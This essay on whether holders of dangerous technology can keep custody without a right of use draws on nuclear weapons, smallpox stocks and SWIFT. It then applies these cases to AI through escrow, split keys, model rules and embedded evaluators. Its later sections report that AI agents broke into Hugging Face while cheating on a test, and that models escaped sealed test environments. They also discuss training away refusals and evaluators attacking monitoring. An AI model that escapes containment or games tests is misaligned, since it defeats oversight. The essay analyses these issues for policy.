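The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge of American atomic weapons, and their agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the stockpile at the turn of the year. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the armed forces soon wanted the bombs back, arguing that they needed instant access. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In May 1948 the military's liaison committee listed the duties of custody as counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons and making them available for training and research, but did not list deciding when to use them. Truman refused to transfer custody to the military that summer.

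The AEC held the atomic bombs but could not use them, because the air force had the aircraft. This made it hard for a general to start an atomic war on his own, but it did not restrain the president, because the 1946 Act let him order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the formal rule that only the president can order the use of atomic weapons to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Department of Defense reaffirmed that rule in 2024.

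Even the limited separation between the bombs and the armed forces soon weakened in practice. At a storage site code-named Baker, eleven AEC employees worked with about 500 servicemen, who guarded the site and did most of the inspection and maintenance. After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman sent bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, so that only the cores would have to be flown out in an emergency. In April 1951 he gave the air force some cores as well. By the time Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, heard about the request for them and called the White House, Truman had already decided. A summary of AEC history in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* quotes Dean calling this the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve".

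President Eisenhower transferred many more weapons to the military but told the AEC in 1955 to keep custody of any with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Some of these were on warships, so the AEC at first sent civilians to sea with them. This proved impractical, and from 1956 the AEC appointed the ships' commanding officers as its custodians. Each captain then held the bombs for the AEC while taking orders from the navy. Another 1956 agreement allowed any of several senior commanders to declare an emergency, which would automatically transfer all weapons still in AEC custody to the military. A 1960 revision reserved that decision for the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them.

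In 1959 Eisenhower gave the Department of Defense custody of all the nuclear weapons stationed with the forces, about 82% of the stockpile. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission saw no practical purpose in keeping the few weapons it still held. Handing them over would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year, and President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. Custody had been completely separate from the military for about three and a half years, and it took nearly seventeen more years for that separation to end entirely.

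No single decision ended the separation between custody and use. The stockpile grew from 169 weapons in 1949 to 12,305 in 1959, too many for a small civilian agency to look after. Soviet missiles cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes, which made bombs in civilian storage of little use for retaliation. The separation was complete only during the American monopoly and for some months afterwards. Having a rival therefore seems to have weakened the separation, even though the rival also limited what the United States could do with its bombs. A sole holder of dangerous AI would not have that reason to remove its barriers, but it might have another, such as fast-moving cyber attacks that it could answer only if its model was ready to run.

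The AEC gained very little from having custody of the bombs. The commissioners thought it would at least give their chairman a chance to advise the president before he used one, and in 1951 Dean left the White House thinking Truman would consult him. There is no sign that the AEC ever withheld bombs to get something else, and any president could have ended such an attempt with a letter.

### What coded locks prevented

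By 1960 some American bombs were loaded on allied aircraft in Europe that were supposed to be ready to take off within 15 minutes. American law required the United States to keep custody of the bombs, which the Department of Defense took to mean that nobody could gain access to a weapon without permission except by force. Representative Chet Holifield thought the United States kept custody until the aircraft took off, but Senator Clinton Anderson thought it was already sharing custody once the bomb was attached. At one base, inspectors found that the only evidence of American control over a loaded aircraft was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

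President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the NATO allies until he had plans for fitting them with coded locks, according to the National Security Archive. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters the correct code. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered them for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether for American or allied use, at an estimated cost of about $23 million.

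In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote that such locks would probably give decisive protection against a deranged individual and would deter troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis. They could not guarantee that a foreign power that seized a weapon would be unable to use it. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock. If the president released it to the American custodian in the field, control would be no tighter than before the locks existed.

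Later locks came closer to solving the problem of seizure, because too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock would disable the weapon. But War on the Rocks notes that crews unlock the warheads for silo-based and submarine missiles before fitting them, so those locks protect only against theft in storage and transit. Other devices and procedures have to prevent an unauthorised launch.

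One of those devices was a panel that had to be set to an eight-digit code before the crew of a Minuteman missile could fire. Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer, maintained that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair has the better evidence. The 1973 manual shows the switches at zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for changing them. The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 doesn't give the old code, but it confirms that crews had it, because it describes removing the code from the control centres so that they could no longer launch independently.

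The Air Force made the change because it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty and needed something to replace that person's oversight. For about fifteen years, then, anyone outside the service would have believed in a barrier that did not exist. This is a serious problem for a holder of AI that wants foreign governments to trust its locks, because those governments would have even less access to its controls than Congress had to the Air Force's.

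Like the AEC's custody, the locks keep the weapon from everybody except the president, who is the person most able to use it for coercion. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the aim as a weapon that always works when the president authorises it and never otherwise.

### Ukraine's inheritance

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. The usual figure is about 1,900 strategic warheads, though counts vary, mainly because of the bombers' weapons. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) lists 130 missiles with six warheads each and 46 with ten, for a total of 1,240 warheads, plus 1,068 nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Ukraine also had 2,883 shorter-range weapons, which it agreed in December 1991 to send to Russia within months.

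The missiles were in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the launch system. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were supposed to decide on any launch together, over a special telephone line, but only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces could actually give the order. Kazakhstan's president told the French foreign minister in January 1992 that Yeltsin had secretly decreed that he could launch in an emergency without consulting the others. If this is true, Ukraine's veto gave it very little protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that AI training runs might need keys from several governments. This would protect each government better, but only if the system could not run without that government's key.

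Estimates of how long the Russian codes would have kept Ukraine from using the nuclear weapons it held differ widely. Time reported during the dispute that Russian officers thought Ukraine was trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year, though the officers had an interest in alarming the West. The Kyiv Independent cites an estimate from the 1990s that Ukraine could have restored its nuclear potential in five to seven years. Harvard's Belfer Center says Ukraine had the scientists and industry to supply the missing parts in a relatively short time.

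These estimates probably refer to different things. A few bombs or cruise missiles might have been usable within a year, since engineers with physical possession of a weapon could study it, rewire it or remove the nuclear material. Keeping an arsenal working for a decade would have required much more. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, points out that Ukraine lacked the nuclear fuel cycle to sustain an independent programme. The human barrier was already weakening in mid-1993, when many missile units, including some that guarded warheads, swore loyalty to Ukraine.

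Ukraine then bargained over the warheads. Its parliament had declared in 1990 that the country intended to become a non-nuclear state, but in November 1993 it ratified an arms-reduction treaty on terms that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of the strategic warheads for the time being. The United States and Russia rejected those terms. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed in Moscow that all the warheads would go to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, beginning with 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and the United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling the weapons. The United States later increased its aid to about $700 million, half of it for the economy.

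On 5 December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments. They did not promise to fight for Ukraine. The introduction to the review forum with Pifer and Budjeryn (2025) contrasts these "assurances" with the meaningful security guarantees that Ukraine needs. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia broke the promise about borders in 2014 and again in 2022.

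People now argue bitterly over whether Ukraine had leverage and wasted it. Yuriy Kostenko, a former minister who took part in the negotiations, calls the surrender of the nuclear weapons a fatal mistake. Others say the weapons were never Ukraine's to give up. By late 2014, nearly half of Ukrainians wanted their country to have nuclear weapons again. Sinovets and Budjeryn found in the archives that Ukrainian leaders hardly thought of the weapons as a deterrent. The leaders claimed to own them, like other Soviet property on Ukrainian territory, and wanted payment and security in exchange for giving them up.

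The deal looks more like the sale of property than the product of a threat. Most of what Ukraine received was closely connected with the warheads: fuel in return for the uranium inside them, money for taking them apart, and promises about its security without them. It also received economic aid, which was less closely connected. Hard bargaining may have done less to secure the promises than Ukrainians sometimes suppose, because Belarus and Kazakhstan put up much less of a fight and received nearly identical memoranda on the same day. But all three may have benefited from Ukraine's stubbornness. Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*, argues that the international rules against new nuclear states also helped bring about disarmament. A country seeking recognition and loans could not easily defy those rules.

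Ukraine's case poses one problem for defenders of custody without a right of use, because Ukraine could not fire a single missile and two much stronger countries still paid it to give the missiles up. They paid partly because they thought the launch codes might be bypassed. If tampering had been certain to ruin the warheads, Ukraine would have had less to bargain with. A custodian of sealed AI weights could have similar bargaining power if others believed it might one day unseal them.

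### Two freezers of smallpox

The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The disease had killed about three in ten people who caught it. Laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the mid-1980s only two have officially kept the live virus. One belongs to the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved its collection to Vector, a former biological weapons institute in Koltsovo, Siberia.

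WHO teams inspect the two laboratories that store smallpox virus every two years, and a WHO committee reviews all research on it. No other institution may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material. But the WHO doesn't guard the freezers or hold keys to them. The American and Russian governments have promised in the Biological Weapons Convention not to make weapons from the virus, and this legal barrier would last only as long as they respected it. If either government decided to break its promise, its own staff could take out a vial the same day.

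One exception was the Soviet Union, which was turning smallpox into a weapon while publicly working to control it. It had proposed the eradication campaign, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and later served as one of the two official custodians of the virus. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme who moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme had made the virus by the ton. WHO oversight of the declared collection did not reveal a military programme elsewhere.

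Yet neither holder is known to have won a concession with smallpox. One reason is that epidemics generally make poor threats. Smallpox is also a poor weapon against a prepared country because a good vaccine exists, which can prevent or lessen the illness even a few days after infection. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States bought enough vaccine for its whole population. Health workers can also contain an outbreak by tracing and vaccinating each patient's contacts, which is how the campaign eradicated the disease.

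Vaccines explain less well why smallpox hasn't been used to coerce the many countries that have little or no vaccine in stock and where almost nobody under forty-five has been vaccinated. Having two holders helps protect these countries. If Russia threatened one of them, the United States could send vaccine, and vice versa. An attack would also have two obvious suspects, each able to compare the virus with its own collection. If one country had been the sole holder and there had been no vaccine, it would have been in a much better position to coerce others, although it would still have had to persuade its target that it was willing to start an epidemic. Both holders also have nuclear weapons, which are faster and easier to aim, so neither has much need to threaten anyone with smallpox.

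It is also doubtful that there are only two holders. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. In 2017 researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had built the related horsepox virus for about $100,000, using pieces of DNA bought by mail. If a small team can do this, the two custodians' control of smallpox depends partly on others choosing not to build it.

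Holding the smallpox virus did give its custodians some power over whether it was destroyed. In 1996 the World Health Assembly resolved that they should destroy it by 30 June 1999. They wanted to keep it for research on drugs and vaccines, and the Assembly postponed the date and later stopped setting one. Some of the research had good results, including an American drug approved in 2018. Still, most members had no way to make the custodians destroy the virus. A charter that requires an AI custodian to delete the weights after ten years might be just as hard to enforce.

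### A network that states could close

SWIFT carries messages between banks and does not hold money. Banks founded it in 1973, and by 2012 more than 10,000 institutions in over 200 countries used it. Its charter was technical, and it prided itself on being neutral. A bank that loses its connection can still try to arrange payments by other means, but they are slower and more expensive, and many foreign banks will not make the effort.

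SWIFT had always been able to disconnect a bank, as any network operator must be. It held back because no law required it to exclude anyone for political reasons and because it had an interest in keeping customers everywhere. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT and its directors if they kept serving listed Iranian banks. On 15 March the Council of the European Union, whose law binds SWIFT as a Belgian company, prohibited supplying financial messaging to Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Two days later SWIFT cut off about thirty of them, a step its chief executive called extraordinary and unprecedented.

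European and American leaders wanted Iran to limit its nuclear programme, which had nothing to do with bank messages. SWIFT itself wanted nothing from Iran, but the governments with jurisdiction over the company used it for their own purposes, as Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints would predict. They did not need to rewrite its charter or take over its management. They had also been reading its traffic for years. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena to trace terrorist money.

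Iran eventually gave way. It accepted an interim agreement in November 2013 and a fuller one in July 2015, which reduced its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, and SWIFT reconnected most of its banks in early 2016. The disconnection was one of several causes. In the same months as the disconnection, the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. Iran had also elected a president who had promised to get the sanctions lifted. The disconnection probably made the other sanctions harder to evade, but nobody can say by how much.

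Later events show how much depended on assurance. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The EU opposed the withdrawal and forbade European firms to obey the renewed American sanctions. SWIFT, which had faced the threat of American penalties, nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks in November, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. No European law required the suspension this time, so Belgian jurisdiction also failed to give Iran the protection it might have expected.

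Instead of making a new agreement, Iran began exceeding the limits of the old one in 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, not far from weapons grade. The earlier model of concession suggests one reason. Suppose that the sanctions cost Iran 100, and that it sees a 90% chance of suffering them if it refuses and a 10% chance if it complies. It should then be willing to concede anything worth less than 80. Once it has complied and seen the sanctions return, it may raise its estimate of the chance after complying to 60%, and it should then concede only what is worth less than 30. The second campaign was also easier to endure because fewer countries joined it.

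SWIFT itself gained nothing and lost customers, and countries that feared being cut off began building alternatives. Russia started its own messaging system in 2014, and China launched a payments network in 2015. Neither had come close to replacing SWIFT by March 2022, when the EU had it disconnect seven Russian banks after the invasion of Ukraine. The war continued, so although cutting off banks puts strong pressure on a government, the government can still refuse to yield if it cares enough about the matter.

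### Which conditions went with restraint

The custodians themselves had little leverage in all four cases, but the SWIFT case shows that others can get more leverage from the same position.

| Custodian | Who could order use | What stood in the way | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | The president | Separate civilian custody | Complete for 3½ years, gone after 20 | No leverage for the AEC |
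| Ukraine | Leaders in Moscow | Russian codes and launch systems | Six months to seven years, on various estimates | Fuel, aid and assurances for Ukraine |
| Smallpox laboratories | Their own governments | A treaty and inspections | As long as each government chose | No known concessions |
| SWIFT | The EU, and in effect the United States | A technical charter and a habit of neutrality | Nearly 40 years | Pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme |

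The most effective restraint on a government was in Ukraine, where a rival controlled the codes. The AEC's custody and SWIFT's charter restrained the custodian only until a government with authority over it wanted something else. Dividing control among people who answer to the same president or legislature therefore gives foreigners very little protection. They are better protected when rivals share control, at least until one rival can do without the others.

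How long a lock has to hold depends on what others could do in the meantime. Two years' warning that Ukraine was breaking the codes on the nuclear weapons it held would have given Russia and the United States time for sanctions, a better offer or an attack. The same lock would have been much less useful on a weapon that nobody else could see or reach. A custodian could copy AI weights to a hidden computer, so the warning might never come. Whether technical locks can make up for that is a separate problem.

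Smallpox had the weakest barrier of the four, but its holders are not known to have won any concessions with it. Each was instead restrained by the vaccine, the other holder and the danger to its own population. Iranian banks had no comparable protection from SWIFT. No other network could replace it, and disconnection did little harm to the countries that ordered it, which could reverse it as soon as Iran agreed to their terms. A company or international body that sold the whole world access to the best AI model would resemble SWIFT in each of these respects, even if its charter strictly barred it from attacking anyone.

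Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed. The two smallpox holders had vaccines, a rival and nuclear weapons at the same time, so nobody knows whether the vaccines alone would have been enough. The critics worry most about a sole holder whose capability other countries can neither defend against nor copy, and none of these custodians was in that position.

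## Can the holder of a dangerous AI be credibly bound not to use it?

The Atomic Energy Commission answered to a president, and Ukraine lacked codes that only Moscow had. A holder with a decisive lead in AI might have no superior or equal able to restrain it, so any restraint would have to be in place before it gained that lead and keep working afterwards. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could bind itself not to threaten other countries' survival, so that its adversaries would see no need to attack first.

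A bare promise would be weak because of two obstacles to reassurance that Patell and Guest identify. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that growth makes today's penalties trivial. Suppose a government with an economy of $30 trillion a year agrees to forfeit $500 billion, or 1.7% of annual output, if it ever uses its AI against a neighbour. If AI then makes the economy twenty times as large, the same penalty is less than 0.1% of annual output.

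The second problem is type shift, which means that leaders and their aims change. If each new administration has a 90% chance of honouring the promise, the chance that four in a row will honour it is 0.9^4, or about 66%. Also, no official has a record of behaving well with so much power.

### Which commitments survive

Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly commitment from research on international crises and add foreclosure guarantees.

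| Commitment | When the holder pays | Example | Value once the holder is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | Weak, unless the penalty is enormous |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent to show good faith | Almost none |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly upkeep of a safety programme | Almost none |
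| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it returned for good conduct | Assets held by a third party | Useful if large enough |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option itself | A model that cannot plan an attack | Complete, if it works |

These verdicts rest on a simple game. The holder is either restrained or aggressive, and only the holder knows which. Its rival watches what the holder does now and decides whether to attack before the holder becomes dominant. Suppose war would leave the holder worse off by 100, and domination would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive holder and nothing to a restrained one.

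A restrained holder would spend up to 100 now to prove its good intentions, since it would lose that much in a war. An aggressive holder would spend up to 1,100, because doing so would let it avoid the war and dominate later. An aggressive holder will therefore match any sum a restrained one is willing to spend, so the rival can't tell them apart by their spending, even if they pay in yearly installments.

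A penalty for breaking a promise works differently, because a holder that keeps its word never incurs it. If the penalty is 50, an aggressive holder that gains 1,000 by breaking its word can promise, break the promise later and still come out 950 ahead. If the penalty is more than 1,000, breaking the promise would leave it worse off, so the rival can rely on the promise even though it still cannot tell which kind of holder it faces.

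It is hard to see who could impose a penalty that large. Voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant holder may not need to deal with them again. A reducible cost doesn't require anyone to impose a penalty later, because the holder has already paid it, but the amount at stake still has to match what domination is worth.

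Only a foreclosure guarantee, which eliminates the option to use the AI, would fully overcome both problems. A richer holder could not buy its way out, and a later leader with different aims could not revive the option. Nobody yet knows how to build such a guarantee for a powerful AI system.

### Rules in the model and limits in the chips

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, in line with promises the United States has already made in the UN Charter. The developer would then train its models to follow the rule. If the training worked perfectly, the models would refuse to help anyone, including the president, attack another country.

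Current training methods come nowhere near making a model reliably obey a rule against its use. Users regularly get models to do things that their developers trained them to refuse. The holder would not need to trick the model, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would therefore need proof that the original model obeyed the rule and that nobody had altered it since. An altered version might look ordinary, since Anthropic already sells Mythos 5.2 as a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards.

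Even an unalterable rule would have gaps. A model that refused to plan an attack might still do ordinary research on sensors or materials that the armed forces could use. It might also help to train a successor that lacked the rule. To close the second gap, each model would have to refuse to work on any successor without the same guarantee. This would be very hard to achieve, and dangerous if it succeeded, because developers might be unable to correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong. The same method could also make somebody's bad principles permanent.

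Limits built into the hardware would be harder to remove than limits in the model. Some researchers propose chips that enforce rules about what runs on them, but the designers of one such scheme say the technology might take several years to develop. The chips also could not prevent misuse of general research. A rival would still have to believe that the holder had no other powerful systems, and ruling out a secret data centre might require tracking large numbers of chips across the United States.

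### Assets and weapons outside the holder's control

In an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its word. Money works poorly here because a patient AI holder could wait for the last repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest think computing power might be better. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet as long as it behaved. If it attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

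The chips abroad would bind the holder only if they were worth a great deal compared with those at home, and each new data centre could change that comparison. A dominant holder might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same moment, before the host could destroy the chips. The host would gain leverage in unrelated disputes, such as one over fishing, because it could threaten to cut off the chips. Few governments would also want their most dangerous models running on machines that foreigners could physically access.

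Escrow could still be useful for a limited time. If the holder could recover its assets only some years after reaching an agreed level of AI, other countries would have those years to negotiate or catch up.

Another way to bind the holder is to build a weapon that can only respond to attack, which Eric Drexler called an active shield in 1987. The weapon would stay locked until it detected signs of an attack. Other governments would need to know that nobody had removed the lock, that the holder was not secretly building unlocked weapons, and that the locked ones made up most of its arsenal. The holder might also feed the weapon false evidence of an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A geographical limit would be easier to trust, since a missile that disables itself over a certain country only has to determine its location.

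Weapons that cannot attack may still make attacks safer for their owner. A perfect missile shield would harm nobody, but it would remove the threat of retaliation that now deters its owner from using other weapons. The shield would reduce the owner's leverage only if those weapons were also limited.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres when it detects that the United States has struck first. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That mechanism was aimed at Iran, and no automatic penalty followed when the United States left the agreement in 2018. The strongest party to a bargain most needs such a device but is also the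 least likely to accept it. Patell and Guest concede that the United States seems very unlikely to agree to any of these mechanisms today.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have pledged to bind themselves in one way, by letting independent evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give such evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise earlier, during training or while a company uses a model internally. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

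The companies and the evaluators then argued over what the public would learn. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* said Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

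Anthropic came closer to its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

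Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they examine. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

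OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, was to have six weeks inside the company from early December to judge OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish its findings on that model. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

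Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has a longer engagement, with six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

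The results so far are modest. By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, and the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. This work is useful, but METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and attacked Anthropic's monitoring before the pledges, so it is hard to credit the pledges with much of it.

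A more basic limit of these arrangements, for a foreign government worried about coercion, is that the evaluators mostly look for models that disobey their developer, whereas a coercer's model would obey. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. An assessor who stays for six weeks is absent for the other 88% of the year. The developers choose the evaluators, and no evaluator can stop a model from running or overrule an order from the US government.

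Still, evaluators can make concealment easier to notice. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can say when a redaction weakened its conclusions or when OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee had told Apollo. A foreign ministry could learn more from a refusal than from a company's own assurances.

Insiders could tell evaluators more if they felt safe doing so. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Either way, other staff may now be more cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel for a centralised government project, in which a surrogate argues the case so that the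 employee can stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them.

### Dividing the keys

Auditors can report a misuse, but several key-holders might be able to block one. A developer could encrypt a model's weights and split the key among five bodies so that any three of them could unlock the model together. Suppose someone proposes a misuse, and each body would agree to it with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three agree is

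10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. If all five answer to one government, they agree or refuse together, and the chance is 10%, as it would be with a single key.

| Who holds the five keys | Chance that three agree to the misuse |
|---|---|
| Five independent bodies | 0.9% |
| Two bodies under one government, three independent | 2.8% |
| Three bodies under one government, two independent | 10% |
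| Five bodies under one government | 10% |

A government that controls three of the five keys doesn't need the other two, so giving those two to foreign key-holders would achieve nothing. Controlling even two keys triples the risk.

Separate governments may also stop deciding independently in an emergency. Suppose one proposal in twenty comes during a crisis that frightens everybody, and each government has a 60% chance of agreeing to a proposal made in a crisis and about a 7% chance of agreeing to any other. Each still agrees to about one proposal in ten overall, but the chance that three agree rises to nearly 4%. Most of that risk comes from the crises, when people would also be most likely to propose a misuse.

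If the five bodies act independently, requiring all five keys would reduce the risk to one in 100,000, but the scheme must also permit legitimate work. If each body is available and willing 90% of the time, at least three of the five can unlock the model 99% of the time, while all five can do so only 59% of the time. A custodian unable to respond to an attack about 40% of the time would soon face pressure to relax the rule. Similar pressure arose over the American military's bombs in civilian storage.

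All of these figures hold only if nobody has a spare copy. To run the model, the key-holders normally have to decrypt it, and whoever controls the computers at that moment may be able to copy the weights. If each session carries a 1% chance that a copy escapes, the chance of at least one escape in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One copy is enough to defeat the scheme, because anyone who has it and enough computing power can run the model without the keys and train away any refusals. Chips that decrypt the weights only internally would make copying harder, but the key-holders would have to trust whoever made the chips.

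### Can rules do the work of rivals?

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson say they think checks of this kind are easier to reverse than competition. When several developers compete, a developer that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to those that sell theirs, and no official has to enforce anything. In a single project, the people who can change the rules might also be the ones who would gain from changing them. They ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful, and say that no plan they have seen seems nearly robust enough. The objection also applies to Davidson's own Pre-Training Project.

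American war powers show how a rule can weaken without anyone repealing it. The law requires a president who starts hostilities without authorisation from Congress to end them within 60 days. But the executive has argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that its strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest note that one proposed reform would cover only combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or seems likely to last, more than a week. That reform might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

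The dispute over evaluators partly supports Hadshar and Davidson. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, and critics could see how far OpenAI fell short partly because Anthropic had given METR more. Critics could not compare a sole holder with a competitor in this way. But competition also discouraged openness, since both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. A sole holder would have a weaker excuse for redactions, though it would probably find others.

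Defenders can answer that certainty is impossible and that rivals need only enough confidence to leave the holder alone. Suppose a rival sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the holder will get one if so, and a 60% chance that the holder would then use it to destroy its rivals. Its estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. If it counts being destroyed as a loss of 1,000 and a preventive war as a loss of 300, it will attack when the risk exceeds 30%. Even if evaluators, escrow and divided keys only persuaded it to lower the last figure to 50%, its estimate of the risk would fall to 28% and it would not attack.

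This addresses the danger of war well, but it does much less to reduce coercion. A government that believes it has a 28% chance of being destroyed would concede a great deal to lower that chance, and even a small chance of catastrophe gives the holder a lot of leverage. Patell and Guest also consider only threats to a country's survival. A holder could keep a commitment not to endanger another country's survival and still threaten to black out a city over a tariff. Being able to make binding commitments might even invite coercion of the holder, because rivals could try to force it into commitments it should refuse.

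### Testing a model without being able to use it

Custody without a right of use is hard to arrange in practice, because a custodian has to run a model to make it safe. Britain's AISI learned what cyber models could do by switching off their safeguards and letting them attack simulated networks. Little more than a network connection separates that test from a real attack. In 2026 the separation failed at both leading companies. The failures included the attack on Hugging Face and, as Tom's Guide recounts, cases in which Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. Because such failures can happen by accident, a holder could cause one deliberately and claim that it was accidental.

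Testing should be easiest to separate from use for cyber capability. A laboratory could test a model on computers with no outside connection and only enough computing power to run a few copies. The holder would need a connection and probably many more copies to coerce a country, and inspectors could look for both. Weapons design is harder to contain because the dangerous product may be a few pages of text, which a tester could carry out or remember. The laboratory could substitute harmless questions for the most dangerous ones, though it would learn less about the real ones. A holder who wanted to coerce others with a design would also still need a factory to make the weapon.

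The separation largely breaks down for AI that improves AI. Research on making a model reliable is AI research, and a model that can find flaws in its own training can help train a stronger successor. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a board limit what automated researchers may do and tighten oversight as they speed up the work. These rules would restrict how the holder uses the AI but would not remove the holder's ability to misuse it.

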